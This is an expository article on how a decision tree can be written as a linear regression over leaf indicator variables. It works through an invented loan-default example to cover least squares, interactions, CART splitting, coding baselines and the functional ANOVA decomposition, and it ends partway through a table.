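# Decision trees as linear models over leaf indicators, and what this offers for interpreting non-linear classifiers

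## Decision trees, linear regression and indicator variables

A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by a series of yes/no tests and gives every input in a group the same output. A linear regression multiplies each input variable by a fixed number and adds up the results. Both can be small enough to print on a page, and textbooks use them as standard examples of models that people can read. A tree is itself a linear regression if the regression's variables record which group an input belongs to, although textbooks tend to present the two models as opposites. This section uses one small invented data set to explain the elementary statistics needed to see why that might matter.

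The data set covers 200 loan applicants. Each has high or low income, has high or low debt, and either repaid the loan or defaulted.

| Income | Debt | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 60 | 6 | 0.10 |
| High | High | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Low | Low | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Low | High | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |

In total, 46 applicants defaulted, a rate of 0.23. High debt triples the default rate among applicants with low incomes but makes no difference among those with high incomes.

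### Classifiers and scores

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class, here "will default" or "will repay". Most classifiers compute a score, such as an estimated probability of default, and then compare it with a threshold. If a bank used the default rates in the table as scores and refused everyone above 0.5, it would turn away only the applicants with low income and high debt. With a threshold of 0.15, it would turn away everyone with a low income. The threshold reflects how costly each kind of mistake is, and the bank can change it without changing the rest of the model. Interpreting a classifier therefore mostly means interpreting the function that maps the inputs to the score.

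If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the average outcome in any group is its default rate. A model that predicts averages therefore predicts probabilities, so methods for predicting numbers also work for classification.

### Linear regression and R²

A linear regression computes its score as

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

where the x's are the input variables. The number b₀ is the intercept. Each other b is a coefficient: the amount by which the score changes when that variable rises by one unit and the others stay where they are.

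The usual way to find these numbers is least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. An applicant's residual is the difference between the actual outcome and the score. If the model has only an intercept, the best choice is the overall mean, 0.23. The average squared residual is then the variance of the outcome, which for a 0/1 outcome is the mean times one minus the mean, or 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.1771.

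R² measures how much of that variance a model removes:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A value of 0 means that the model does no better than the overall mean, and 1 means that it predicts every outcome exactly.

"High income" is a category, so it needs a numerical code before it can enter a regression. The standard device is an indicator variable, also known as a dummy variable, which is 1 for members of a category and 0 for everyone else. Let LowIncome be 1 for applicants with low incomes. Least squares then gives

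score = 0.10 + 0.26 × LowIncome

The intercept is the default rate of the high-income group, and the coefficient is the gap between that rate and the low-income rate of 0.36. The regression's R² is 0.095. Coding high income as 1 instead would give 0.36 − 0.26 × HighIncome, which makes the same predictions. A category with three values, such as employed, self-employed and unemployed, needs two indicators, and the intercept covers the third value as the baseline. A third indicator would be redundant because the three always add up to 1.

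### What an interaction is

With a second indicator for high debt, least squares gives

score = 0.02 + 0.26 × LowIncome + 0.20 × HighDebt

This model fits badly because it gives high debt the same effect at both income levels. Applicants with high income and high debt get a score of 0.22, more than double their actual default rate of 0.10, while those with low income and high debt get 0.48, below their actual rate of 0.60. High debt adds nothing to the default rate at high incomes and 0.40 at low incomes, and the model's coefficient of 0.20 lies between the two.

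Changing the coefficients cannot fix this, because the regression is an additive function, a sum of terms that each depend on one variable. Any such function of income and debt has the form f(income) + g(debt). Moving from low debt to high debt changes it by g(high) − g(low), which does not depend on income, so debt must have the same effect in both income groups, whatever shape f and g have. Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes/no outcomes, passes the sum through an S-shaped curve to keep the score between 0 and 1. It fails here too, because debt has no effect in one group and a positive effect in the other, and no change of scale can make those effects equal.

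An interaction is the part of a function that no sum of one-variable terms can reproduce. It means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Rose Hartman, in teaching material that uses asthma as its example, points out that "the effect of A depends on B" and "the effect of B depends on A" are statistically the same thing. Penn State's *Impact of Removing a Necessary Interaction Term out of the Model* gives a more extreme example, with contrived data in which the outcome falls as x rises in one group and climbs as x rises in the other. A regression with one slope for both groups averages the two trends, so it can make x look nearly irrelevant even though x matters in both groups.

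A linear regression can represent an interaction if someone adds a product of the variables involved. LowIncome × HighDebt is 1 only for applicants with both properties, and including it gives

score = 0.10 + 0.10 × LowIncome + 0 × HighDebt + 0.40 × (LowIncome × HighDebt)

which matches all four default rates. R² rises from 0.150 to 0.204. That may still look poor for a model that reproduces every rate in the table, but the outcomes are 0s and 1s, and no function of income and debt can tell which 24 of the 40 riskiest applicants will default.

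Somebody has to choose which products to include in a linear regression, whereas a tree-growing algorithm finds its own splits. Two variables give only one possible product, but 30 give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Stanford's *Decision Trees and Random Forests* uses this problem to introduce trees, with an analyst who is building a pricing tool for Airbnb hosts and has to choose the interactions by hand.

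### How a tree grows

A split is a yes/no test on one input variable that divides a group in two. The best-known method for choosing splits is CART ("classification and regression trees"), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all the data in one group and tries every variable, and every cut-off if the variable is numerical. It computes how much each candidate split would reduce impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes within a group are. It makes the split that reduces impurity most, then repeats the search within each new group. In a regression tree, impurity is the variance of the outcome within the group (*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, 2024). Classification trees often use the Gini index, which for two classes is twice that variance and so leads to the same split.

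The loan data offer two candidates for the first split.

- **Income.** The two groups of 100 have default rates of 0.10 and 0.36, each 0.13 away from the overall rate. The variance falls by 0.13² = 0.0169.
- **Debt.** The 120 applicants with low debt have a rate of 0.15, and the 80 with high debt a rate of 0.35. The variance falls by 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096.

Income gives the larger reduction, so the tree splits on income first. Splitting the high-income group on debt would not reduce the variance, because both halves have a rate of 0.10, so that group stays whole. In the low-income group, a split on debt separates cases with a rate of 0.20 from cases with a rate of 0.60. This reduces the variance of the full data set by another 0.0192, more than the first split did. The resulting tree has three terminal groups, or leaves.

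| Leaf | Path from the top | Applicants | Defaults | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High income | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| B | Low income, low debt | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |
| C | Low income, high debt | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |

Each leaf's score is the average outcome of the training cases in it. As noted earlier, this average is a probability when the outcome is yes/no (Marco Taboga, StatLect lecture notes, 2021). The tree's R² is 0.204, the same as for the regression with the product term, but the tree didn't require anyone to specify that term.

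Growing a classifier by reducing variance makes sense because a useful split may not reduce the number of mistakes by itself. In the loan data, with a threshold of 0.5 and no splits, the model predicts that everyone repays and is wrong 46 times. After a split on income, both groups are still below 0.5, so the model is still wrong 46 times, and a split on debt does no better. The number of mistakes falls to 38 only once both splits are in place, so an algorithm that looked only for fewer mistakes would have no basis for choosing the first split.

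This way of building a tree is greedy, meaning that each step takes the best single split available without looking ahead. *Decision trees*, a course page from the Swiss technical university EPFL, warns that the best single split need not be the first split of the best tree. For the loan data it happens to be. Starting with debt and then dividing the high-debt group by income also produces three leaves, but removes 0.0346 of the variance, compared with 0.0361 for the greedy tree. In general, though, greedy growing can miss a variable that is useful only in combination with another.

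Practitioners accepted greedy trees for decades because finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, which in practice means that the worst cases quickly become unmanageable as the problem grows. Newer algorithms find optimal trees often enough to be useful, and *On the Statistical Optimality of Optimal Decision Trees* (2026) reports that these are more accurate than greedy trees with the same number of leaves.

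A tree-growing algorithm also needs a stopping rule. If it keeps splitting until every leaf holds one case, the tree fits the training data perfectly but has mostly learned noise. Taboga illustrates this overfitting with inflation data that have 113 input variables and only 162 training observations. A tree at most four splits deep reached an R² of 0.82 on the training data, but 0.71 and 0.48 on two test sets of 54 observations each. When Taboga required at least ten observations in each leaf, the training R² fell to 0.68 and the test figures changed to 0.67 and 0.56. Another common remedy is to grow a large tree and then prune the branches that contribute least.

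### Two kinds of readable model

Linear regression is usually described as readable but rigid, and trees as flexible. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2025) illustrates the rigidity with age. A linear model's score has to change by the same amount with every year of age, whereas the risk that someone reoffends should fall with age and then level off. Trees have no such constraint. Breiman gave them an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin argues that the B applies to CART, which optimizes no overall objective, and that Breiman was wrong to extend it to trees in general.

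More flexible models do not always predict better, however. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, none of the more complex methods beat logistic regression.

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) finds that linear models and trees belong to two separate paradigms of readability. People understand a linear model through the form of its equation. Each variable makes its own contribution, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so knowing how the model behaves at one point is enough to know how it behaves at every other. A tree is understood through the way it divides up the inputs, and knowledge of one region does not carry over to another. For example, knowing that leaf A has a score of 0.10 does not help predict the score in leaf C. Trees also stay readable only while they are small. According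 to Räz, the only functions that belong to both families are constants, which are trees with no splits.

The history of trees fits this separation poorly. One of the first tree-growing programs, the Automatic Interaction Detector of the early 1960s, came directly out of regression with indicator variables. Morgan, Solenberger and Nagara recount the reasoning in *History and Future of Binary Segmentation Programs*. Replacing each predictor in a survey with a set of 1/0 variables allowed for nonlinear effects, but the effects of different predictors were still additive. Splitting the sample repeatedly, each time choosing the split that most reduced the error variance, allowed for interactions as well.

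Their example uses the hourly earnings of 5,235 American family heads in the 1980s. The first split separates college graduates, who averaged $19.48, from everyone else, who averaged $10.81. Several splits further down, among married male graduates in their thirties, those who had left the state they grew up in averaged $25.30 and those who had stayed averaged $16.86. No such split appears among people without degrees. An analyst using ordinary regression would have had to guess that education, age, marital status and moving away belong together in one term.

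Räz's conclusion also depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that the inputs to the tree are the original variables, before any splitting. If the variables are instead indicators for the leaves, every tree is linear. Seeing trees this way could be useful because linear models have many tools, including coefficients with a definite meaning, methods for keeping only the few terms that matter, and standard errors. If those tools carry over, they might help with models that are much harder to read than a three-leaf tree. *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an essay about models that add up a hundred or so small trees, identifies interaction as the main reason that nobody can follow them.

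A linear model that relies on heavily engineered variables for its accuracy may lose the readability that was the reason for choosing it. Räz reports a version of this worry from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, and it applies to leaf indicators because they are engineered variables. The coefficient on leaf C is easy to read, but "low income and high debt" is already a small model, and in a deep tree a single leaf can take a dozen conditions to describe.

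## How a tree becomes a regression on its leaves

The loan tree has three leaves, so it needs three leaf indicators. Let A be 1 for applicants in leaf A and 0 for everyone else, and define B and C in the same way. The whole tree is then one equation:

score = 0.10 × A + 0.20 × B + 0.60 × C

An applicant with a low income and high debt has A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1, which gives 0.60. For a tree with k leaves, the equation is

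f(x) = c₁ × 1{x in R₁} + c₂ × 1{x in R₂} + … + cₖ × 1{x in Rₖ}

where x is an input, R₁ is the set of inputs that end up in the first leaf, and c₁ is that leaf's output. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The leaves cover all possible inputs and never overlap, so the sum always has exactly one non-zero term, as *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) points out.

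A tree is a regression on its leaves because least squares, with the leaf indicators as variables, gives the same numbers that CART assigns to the leaves. The equation alone is not enough to show this, since any function with a finite number of values fits that form.

### Why least squares returns the leaf averages

A regression starts from a data matrix with one row per case and one column per variable. The loan matrix has 200 rows of only three kinds.

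| Applicants | A | B | C | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with high income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 with low income and low debt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| 40 with low income and high debt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

Two columns are orthogonal if multiplying them row by row and adding up the products gives zero. Columns A and B are orthogonal because no applicant is in both leaves, so every product is zero. The columns for any two leaves of the same tree are orthogonal for the same reason.

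Because each applicant belongs to one leaf, the sum of squared residuals breaks up into a separate sum for each leaf, and each coefficient appears in only one of them. The coefficient on C affects only the 40 applicants in leaf C. Of these, 24 have an outcome of 1 and 16 have an outcome of 0, so their part of the sum is

24(1 − c)² + 16c²

The derivative with respect to c is 80c − 48, which is zero at c = 0.60. In general, the derivative of a leaf's sum Σ(yᵢ − c)² is −2Σ(yᵢ − c). It is zero when c times the number of cases equals the total of their outcomes, so c is their average. This is a minimum because a sum of squares curves upwards. Domke gives the same argument for a general tree in *Trees*.

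The standard matrix formula for least squares, (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀy, gives the same coefficients, where Z is the data matrix and y is the column of outcomes. Because the columns of Z are orthogonal, ZᵀZ is a diagonal matrix with the leaf sizes 100, 60 and 40 on its diagonal. The entries of Zᵀy are the numbers of defaults in each leaf, 10, 12 and 24. Inverting a diagonal matrix means inverting each diagonal entry, so the coefficients are 10/100, 12/60 and 24/40.

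Splitting a leaf changes nothing outside that leaf, whereas adding a variable to most regressions changes the coefficients of the variables already there. Fomby (2014), in *Trees as Indicator Regressions*, shows this with data on Boston house values. The first split, on the share of lower-status residents in a neighbourhood, gives two leaves with average values of $30,070 and $17,740. The next split divides the more expensive leaf by number of rooms into leaves averaging $26,570 and $40,690, while the other leaf stays at $17,740.

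### What an intercept does

The loan equation has no intercept, although most regression software adds one by default. An intercept adds a column of ones to the data matrix, which is redundant here because A + B + C = 1 for every applicant. Adding 0.05 to the intercept and subtracting 0.05 from all three coefficients would leave every score unchanged. With an intercept, least squares therefore has no unique solution, and ZᵀZ has no inverse.

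The remedy is to drop one column. Statistics LibreTexts' *Multicollinearity and Categorical Independent Variables* works through the options for 12 farms that grow wheat, corn or soybeans. Without an intercept, the coefficients are the average profits per acre, which are 845.75 for wheat, 678.50 for corn and 562.25 for soybeans. Dropping the wheat column instead makes wheat the baseline, so the intercept is 845.75 and the other coefficients are the differences from wheat, −167.25 for corn and −283.50 for soybeans.

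The same options apply to the loan tree. Another is to keep all three columns and fix the intercept at the overall default rate.

| Coding | Intercept | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept | none | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Baseline A | 0.10 | none | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| Baseline B | 0.20 | −0.10 | none | +0.40 |
| Baseline C | 0.60 | −0.50 | −0.40 | none |
| Overall rate as intercept | 0.23 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.37 |

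All five rows give identical scores. Least squares predictions depend on the data matrix only through its projection matrix, which turns the observed outcomes into fitted values. *Dummy Variables*, a set of econometrics notes, shows that this matrix is the same whichever category the analyst drops.

A leaf's coefficient, including its sign, depends on the choice of baseline. Leaf B's coefficient is positive if the baseline is leaf A, negative if it is leaf C, and slightly negative if it is the average applicant. Carnegie Mellon University's *Reference categories for discrete predictors* gives an example with real data, comparing children's test scores by when their mothers worked. Mothers who started work in the child's second or third year have a coefficient of +3.85 if the baseline is mothers who did not work in the first three years, but −1.36 if it is mothers who worked full time in the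 first year.

A coefficient on a leaf indicator is therefore a comparison with the baseline leaf, unless the model has no intercept. The Carnegie Mellon notes recommend choosing the baseline that fits the question, and leaving out the intercept if no baseline stands out. In the loan tree, if A is the baseline, the coefficients show how much riskier the other groups are than people with high incomes. If B is the baseline, the coefficient on C isolates the effect of high debt among people with low incomes, because B and C differ only in the last split.

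Coding also matters when simplifying the model by removing terms. Jerome Friedman, one of the statisticians behind CART, explains in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* (1990) that removing a leaf's term leaves a hole where the model predicts zero. Without the C term, the loan equation would give the riskiest applicants a score of 0. With leaf A as the baseline, removing the C term and refitting would instead merge leaf C with leaf A. Applicants with low income and high debt would then share a score of 0.24 with everyone who has a high income, while the less risky group in leaf B kept a separate term. Neither model is sensible, so Friedman removes splits instead of leaves, which merges two neighbouring leaves into the group they came from. In the loan tree, B and C would become a single low-income leaf with a score of 0.36. Standard methods for selecting variables do not account for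 this structure unless someone builds it in.

### Probabilities, log-odds and class labels

For a yes/no outcome such as default, many analysts would use logistic regression instead of least squares. If p is the probability of default, logistic regression models the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a linear function of the variables. Log-odds are zero when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it.

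Logistic regression picks the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable. With leaf indicators as the variables, this problem also breaks up by leaf. The logarithm of the probability of the outcomes in leaf C is

24 ln p + 16 ln(1 − p)

and its derivative, 24/p − 16/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.60. The fitted probability is again the leaf's default rate, and the coefficient is the log-odds of that rate.

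| Leaf | Defaults : repayments | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 : 90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| B | 12 : 48 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| C | 24 : 16 | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Linear and logistic regression, which usually give different predictions, agree here because each leaf has its own coefficient, so either model can match every leaf's rate exactly. Only the scale of the coefficients differs. With leaf A as the baseline, the logistic coefficients are +0.81 for B and +2.60 for C. Raising e to those powers gives odds ratios of 2.25 and 13.5, but the probabilities in B and C are only 2 and 6 times the probability in A. Reading 13.5 as a ratio of probabilities would therefore overstate the risk in leaf C more than twofold.

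The logistic version fails when a leaf contains only one class. Suppose none of the 100 high-income applicants had defaulted. Least squares would give leaf A a coefficient of 0. In the logistic model, the outcomes become more probable as p approaches 0, so the best log-odds are minus infinity. Software stops at a large negative number that depends on its stopping rule and has no useful meaning. If leaf A is also the baseline, the coefficients on B and C go to plus infinity, so one pure leaf means that none of the coefficients can be interpreted. A tree grown until every leaf is pure has this problem in every leaf.

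One common fix is to add half a case of each class to the leaf, which would give leaf A log-odds of about −5.3. Another is to penalize large coefficients. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues, 2025) fits penalized models, including logistic ones, to variables derived from a tree's splits. A penalty keeps the coefficients finite, but the fitted probabilities no longer equal the observed rates.

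For more than two classes, an analyst can run one regression per class, with an outcome of 1 for that class and 0 for the others. If the bank distinguished late payment from no payment, it would run three regressions on the same three columns. Each leaf would get three coefficients, the shares of its members in each class, which would add up to 1. The growing rule also carries over, because the variances of these 0/1 outcomes in a leaf add up to the Gini index, according to lecture slides from CISPA, a German research centre.

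Many classification trees output only a label. Course slides from KTH, the Swedish technical university, define a classification tree's output as the most common class in the leaf. For the loan tree, this means "repay" in A and B and "default" in C, or coefficients of 0, 0 and 1. These coefficients also solve a regression on the leaf indicators that minimizes absolute errors instead of squared ones. In leaf C, the sum of absolute errors for a coefficient c between 0 and 1 is 24(1 − c) + 16c, which is smallest at c = 1. The labels don't show that applicants in leaf B default twice as often as those in leaf A.

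Labels also barely constrain the coefficients. In *Generalization in decision trees and DNF* (1997), Golea, Bartlett and colleagues wrote a two-class tree as a weighted sum of leaf indicators, with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other. The sign of the sum gives the class, and since only one indicator is ever non-zero, any positive weights produce the same labels. Golea and colleagues used this freedom to prove bounds on how often a tree misclassifies new cases. A natural choice in their analysis is to weight each leaf by its share of the training data, which would give the loan tree coefficients of −0.5, −0.3 and +0.2. Leaf A gets the largest weight because it holds the most data, regardless of its low default rate. The resulting bound depends on an "effective number of leaves", which equals the actual number if the data are spread evenly and falls to 1 if they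 all land in one leaf.

### The score as an average of past outcomes

The same regression can also be read one training case at a time. The score for a new applicant x is

f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + w₂(x)y₂ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ

where the y's are the outcomes of the n training cases. The weight wᵢ(x) is one divided by the size of x's leaf if case i is in that leaf, and zero otherwise. For an applicant in leaf C, each of the 40 earlier applicants in that leaf has a weight of 1/40, and the other 160 have no weight. These weights are the entries of the projection matrix, so they do not depend on the choice of baseline.

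StatLect compares this to the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts an outcome by averaging the outcomes of similar cases, typically giving less weight to cases that are further away. A tree gives equal weight to every case inside the leaf and none to those outside it. If debt were measured in dollars, a past applicant just above the cut-off would count fully towards leaf C, while one just below it would not count at all.

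Reading the tree this way lets the bank explain a decision without coefficients. It could tell a rejected applicant that 24 of the 40 earlier applicants in the same group had defaulted. Whether those 40 people are the right comparison depends on how the algorithm chose the leaves.

### Fixed leaves and learned leaves

So far we have taken the leaves as given, which makes the tree linear in its coefficients and gives least squares an exact solution. Choosing the leaves is a different kind of problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *Classification and Regression Trees* (2008) recommends putting all the effort into finding a good tree, because the outputs are just averages once the tree is fixed.

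Polynomial regression is non-linear in x but still counts as a linear model, because the analyst decides to use x and x² before looking at the outcomes. In *Random forests for spatially dependent data*, Saha, Basu and Datta (2020) distinguish models with variables fixed in advance, which are linear in their parameters, from trees, which are grown by a non-linear, greedy search that uses the outcomes to construct the variables.

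Each step of that search does consist of linear regressions. *Sparse nearest neighbor Cholesky matrices in spatial statistics* (2021) describes tree growing as greedy least squares over a set of eligible 0/1 matrices. The first split of the loan data has two such matrices, one with columns for high and low income and the other with columns for high and low debt. The search chooses the income matrix because it leaves smaller squared residuals. With many numerical variables there are far more candidates, up to one cut-off per training case for each variable by Domke's count.

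A small change to the data shows why the search matters. Suppose that three of the applicants with high income and high debt had defaulted instead of repaying, so that this group had 7 defaults among 40 applicants instead of 4. If the leaves stay the same, leaf A's score rises from 0.10 to 0.13 and the other two scores do not move. If CART grows the tree again, debt now beats income as the first split, with a variance reduction of 0.0135 against 0.0132. Limited to three leaves, the new tree looks like this:

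| Leaf of the new tree | Applicants | Defaults | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 120 | 18 | 0.15 |
| High debt, high income | 40 | 7 | 0.175 |
| High debt, low income | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |

The score for applicants with low income and low debt falls from 0.20 to 0.15, even though the only change is that more people with high incomes defaulted. This cannot happen with fixed leaves, because each score is then an average with no negative weights, so extra defaults can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The formula for f(x) is the same, but its weights have changed because they depend on the outcomes. Standard errors from an ordinary regression ignore this dependence.

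Treating each step as a regression lets an analyst replace ordinary least squares with a method better suited to the data. Saha and colleagues work with measurements from nearby places, whose errors tend to be correlated. Statisticians prefer generalized least squares for such data because it takes the correlations into account. In its usual form, CART compares outcomes only within the group it is splitting, which leaves out correlations between groups. A regression on all the leaf indicators can include them, so Saha and colleagues use generalized least squares at every split.

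They tested the change on simulated data in which the true average jumps from 1 to 1.5 when the input passes 0.5. Over 100 simulated data sets, the cut-offs from both versions averaged close to 0.5, but those from ordinary least squares were often far from it, while those from the generalized version were almost always close. The leaf coefficients in their method are no longer simple averages, because outcomes in one leaf carry information about the errors in another. The rule that a coefficient equals its leaf's average therefore holds for ordinary least squares but may not hold for a tree fitted another way.

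### How the idea developed

The regression view is about as old as tree growing. Morgan and Sonquist introduced the Automatic Interaction Detector in *Problems in the Analysis of Survey Data, and a Proposal* (1963), and it developed from regression with indicator variables. According to Loh's *Brief history of classification and regression trees* (2015), CART kept that program's greedy search but replaced its stopping rules with pruning and used cross-validation to choose the tree's size.

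In 1990, Friedman made the connection to regression explicit by rewriting tree growing as stepwise regression, in which an algorithm adds variables one at a time. The procedure starts with a single variable that equals 1 for every observation. Each split replaces one variable with two, by multiplying it by the indicator for each side of the split, and a linear regression then refits the coefficients. Friedman wanted this version because it suggested improvements that the usual picture of cutting a space into boxes did not, such as replacing the sharp steps with sloping lines and keeping the original variable after a split.

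Later authors reached the same equation for other purposes. Golea and colleagues wanted error bounds, and Fomby wrote a note to teach trees to students who already knew regression. Fomby tells them that trees are "nothing more than regression models based on binary indicator variables", and adds that the computer has to find the split points by trying them out.

Recent papers describe somewhat different links between trees and linear models. Saha and colleagues use leaf indicators to rewrite the rule for choosing splits, and they call the link between least squares and random forests well known. Agarwal and colleagues call the link between trees and linear models "seemingly little known", but they are concerned with the finished tree, and their regression has one variable for each split instead of one for each leaf. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) also gives the regression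 on splits, which produces the same predictions as the regression on leaves but ties each coefficient to a single input variable.

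## How leaf variables carry interactions

The loan tree captures the interaction between income and debt, although its regression only adds up three separate variables. It can do so because each leaf indicator already combines the conditions on the path to that leaf. Let L be 1 for applicants with low incomes and 0 for everyone else, and let H be 1 for applicants with high debt. A product of 0/1 variables is 1 only if every factor is 1, so the leaf indicators are

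A = 1 − L,  B = L(1 − H),  C = LH

Putting these into the tree's equation gives

score = 0.10(1 − L) + 0.20L(1 − H) + 0.60LH = 0.10 + 0.10L + 0.40LH

This is the earlier regression with a product term, but here the product comes from the tree's second split. The product's coefficient, 0.40, is the difference between the scores in leaves C and B.

### How many variables a leaf can combine

Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, write every leaf of a tree ensemble as a product of conditions on the variables along its path. A leaf that lies d splits below the top is a product of d conditions, so it can hold an interaction of up to d variables. It usually contributes simpler terms as well. If the path to a leaf requires x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1, its indicator is

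(1 − x)(1 − y)z = z − xz − yz + xyz

which contains a one-variable term, two products of pairs and one product of all three.

A path that tests the same variable twice combines fewer variables than it has splits. If one split tests whether income is above $30,000 and the next tests whether it is below $50,000, together they define an income band, which depends on income alone. *Function Trees* (2024) likewise defines the level of an interaction as the number of different variables between a node and the root, for a related model that has curves at its nodes instead of yes/no tests. Some software lets the analyst list the variables that may share a path, so trees can grow deep without producing high-order interactions.

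An ordinary regression with the same flexibility would need a very large number of terms. With p yes/no variables, there are 2ᵖ − 1 possible terms, counting single variables and products of every size. For 30 variables, that is more than a billion. Numerical variables also need cut-offs. With ten possible cut-offs each, the 435 pairs counted earlier become 43,500 products, and the 4,060 triples become about four million. By comparison, a tree with eight leaves uses eight products.

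The tree uses so few products because the growing procedure never evaluates most of the others. *Structures and Assumptions* (2010), a paper about interactions between genes, describes tree growing as a limited path through a huge class of product models. This is why greedy growing can miss a pure interaction, in which no variable has an average effect on its own. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* considers adding every pairwise product as a candidate variable. With 30 variables, this would raise the number of candidates at each split from 30 to 465, bringing back many of the products that greedy growing leaves out.

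### How much of a tree is interaction

Like a leaf's coefficient, the coefficient on a product depends on the coding, so it is a poor guide to the size of an interaction. If D is 1 for applicants with low debt, the loan tree becomes

score = 0.10 + 0.50L − 0.40LD

The scores have not changed, but the coefficient on low income has grown from 0.10 to 0.50 and the coefficient on the product is now negative. Neither equation has a term for debt alone, even though applicants with high debt default more than twice as often on average. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that such rewriting can make identical models appear to support contradictory conclusions.

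Their remedy is the functional ANOVA decomposition. The name comes from "analysis of variance", and the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition for independent variables in 1948. It writes a function as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

where f₀ is the average of the function, each fⱼ is the effect of one variable (a "main effect"), each fⱼₖ is an interaction between two variables, and so on up to an interaction of all of them. To make the terms unique, every effect and interaction has to average to zero over each of its variables. An interaction that had a non-zero average over debt for low-income applicants, for example, would contain something that an income effect could express by itself.

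In the loan data, 40% of applicants have high debt at both income levels, so income and debt are independent and the terms follow from simple averages. The constant is the overall rate, 0.23. Low-income applicants have an average score of 0.36, so the income effect is +0.13 for them and −0.13 for everyone else. Applicants with high debt average 0.35 and those with low debt 0.15, so the debt effects are +0.12 and −0.08. The interaction is what remains of the score after subtracting the constant and both effects.

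| Income | Debt | Constant | Income effect | Debt effect | Interaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 0.23 | −0.13 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 0.10 |
| High | High | 0.23 | −0.13 | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Low | Low | 0.23 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| Low | High | 0.23 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.12 | 0.60 |

The first two rows are both in leaf A and have the same score, but their interactions differ. The debt effect is an average over everyone. Debt makes no difference at high incomes, so the interaction has to cancel the debt effect there.

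Lengerich and colleagues compute the decomposition by purification, which moves averages from higher-order terms into lower-order ones without changing any score. For the loan tree, purification starts from 0.10 + 0.10L + 0.40LH.

1. For low-income applicants, the product term averages 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 over debt. Moving this to the income effect leaves −0.16 for low debt and +0.24 for high debt. The term is still zero for applicants with high incomes.
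2. Half of the applicants have low incomes, so the remaining term averages −0.08 over income for low debt and +0.12 for high debt. These averages move to the debt effect, and what is left is the interaction in the table.
3. The income effect is now 0.10L + 0.16L = 0.26L, which averages 0.13. Moving that to the constant raises it from 0.10 to 0.23.

When the variables are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The tree's explained variance of 0.0361 splits into 0.0169 for income, 0.0096 for debt and 0.0096 for the interaction, or about 47%, 27% and 27%. The unpurified product term has a variance of 0.0256, more than two and a half times that of the interaction. The tree's second split reduced the variance by 0.0192, and the decomposition shows that half of this reduction is a plain debt effect and half is interaction.

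A path with two variables therefore need not involve any interaction. The additive model from the first section, 0.02 + 0.26 × LowIncome + 0.20 × HighDebt, gives four different scores. A tree would need four leaves to reproduce it, and every path would contain both income and debt. Trees can only represent a second variable's effect by splitting the groups that earlier splits created, so variables with purely additive effects still appear on the same paths.

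Some methods nevertheless use paths to search for interactions. *Signed iterative random forests to identify enhancer-associated transcription factor binding* (2018) collects combinations of variables, with their split directions, that often occur on the same path in a random forest. Leaf C would contribute the combination of low income and high debt. This can narrow a huge number of possible interactions to a list of candidates, but a combination's frequency does not measure the size of its interaction.

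The wording of a leaf's rule can also mislead. Leaf C describes an "and", because the score is high only if income is low and debt is high. Lengerich and colleagues compare "and" with "or" for two yes/no variables whose four combinations are equally common. After purification, the two functions have the same main effects, and their interactions differ only in sign. Both are an "exclusive or" (one condition or the other, but not both) with main effects added.

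### Correlated inputs

Simple averages don't separate the effects of individual inputs from their interaction when the inputs are correlated. Suppose the bank uses the same tree on 200 new applicants, and low income usually goes with high debt: 80 have high income and low debt, 80 have low income and high debt, and the other two groups have 20 each. The average score is now 0.31. Low-income applicants average 0.21 above it, and applicants with high debt average 0.19 above it. Adding both differences to 0.31 gives 0.71 for leaf C, but its actual score is 0.60, so the interaction would have to be −0.11. The interaction turns negative because most low-income applicants also have high debt, so adding the two differences counts much of the same difference twice.

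Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended the decomposition to such data with a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. An interaction must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its variables, but the effects of different variables may be correlated. For the new applicants, this condition gives an income effect of ±0.15, a debt effect of ±0.10 and the interactions in the last column.

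| Income | Debt | Interaction, original applicants | Interaction, new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | +0.08 | +0.04 |
| High | High | −0.12 | −0.16 |
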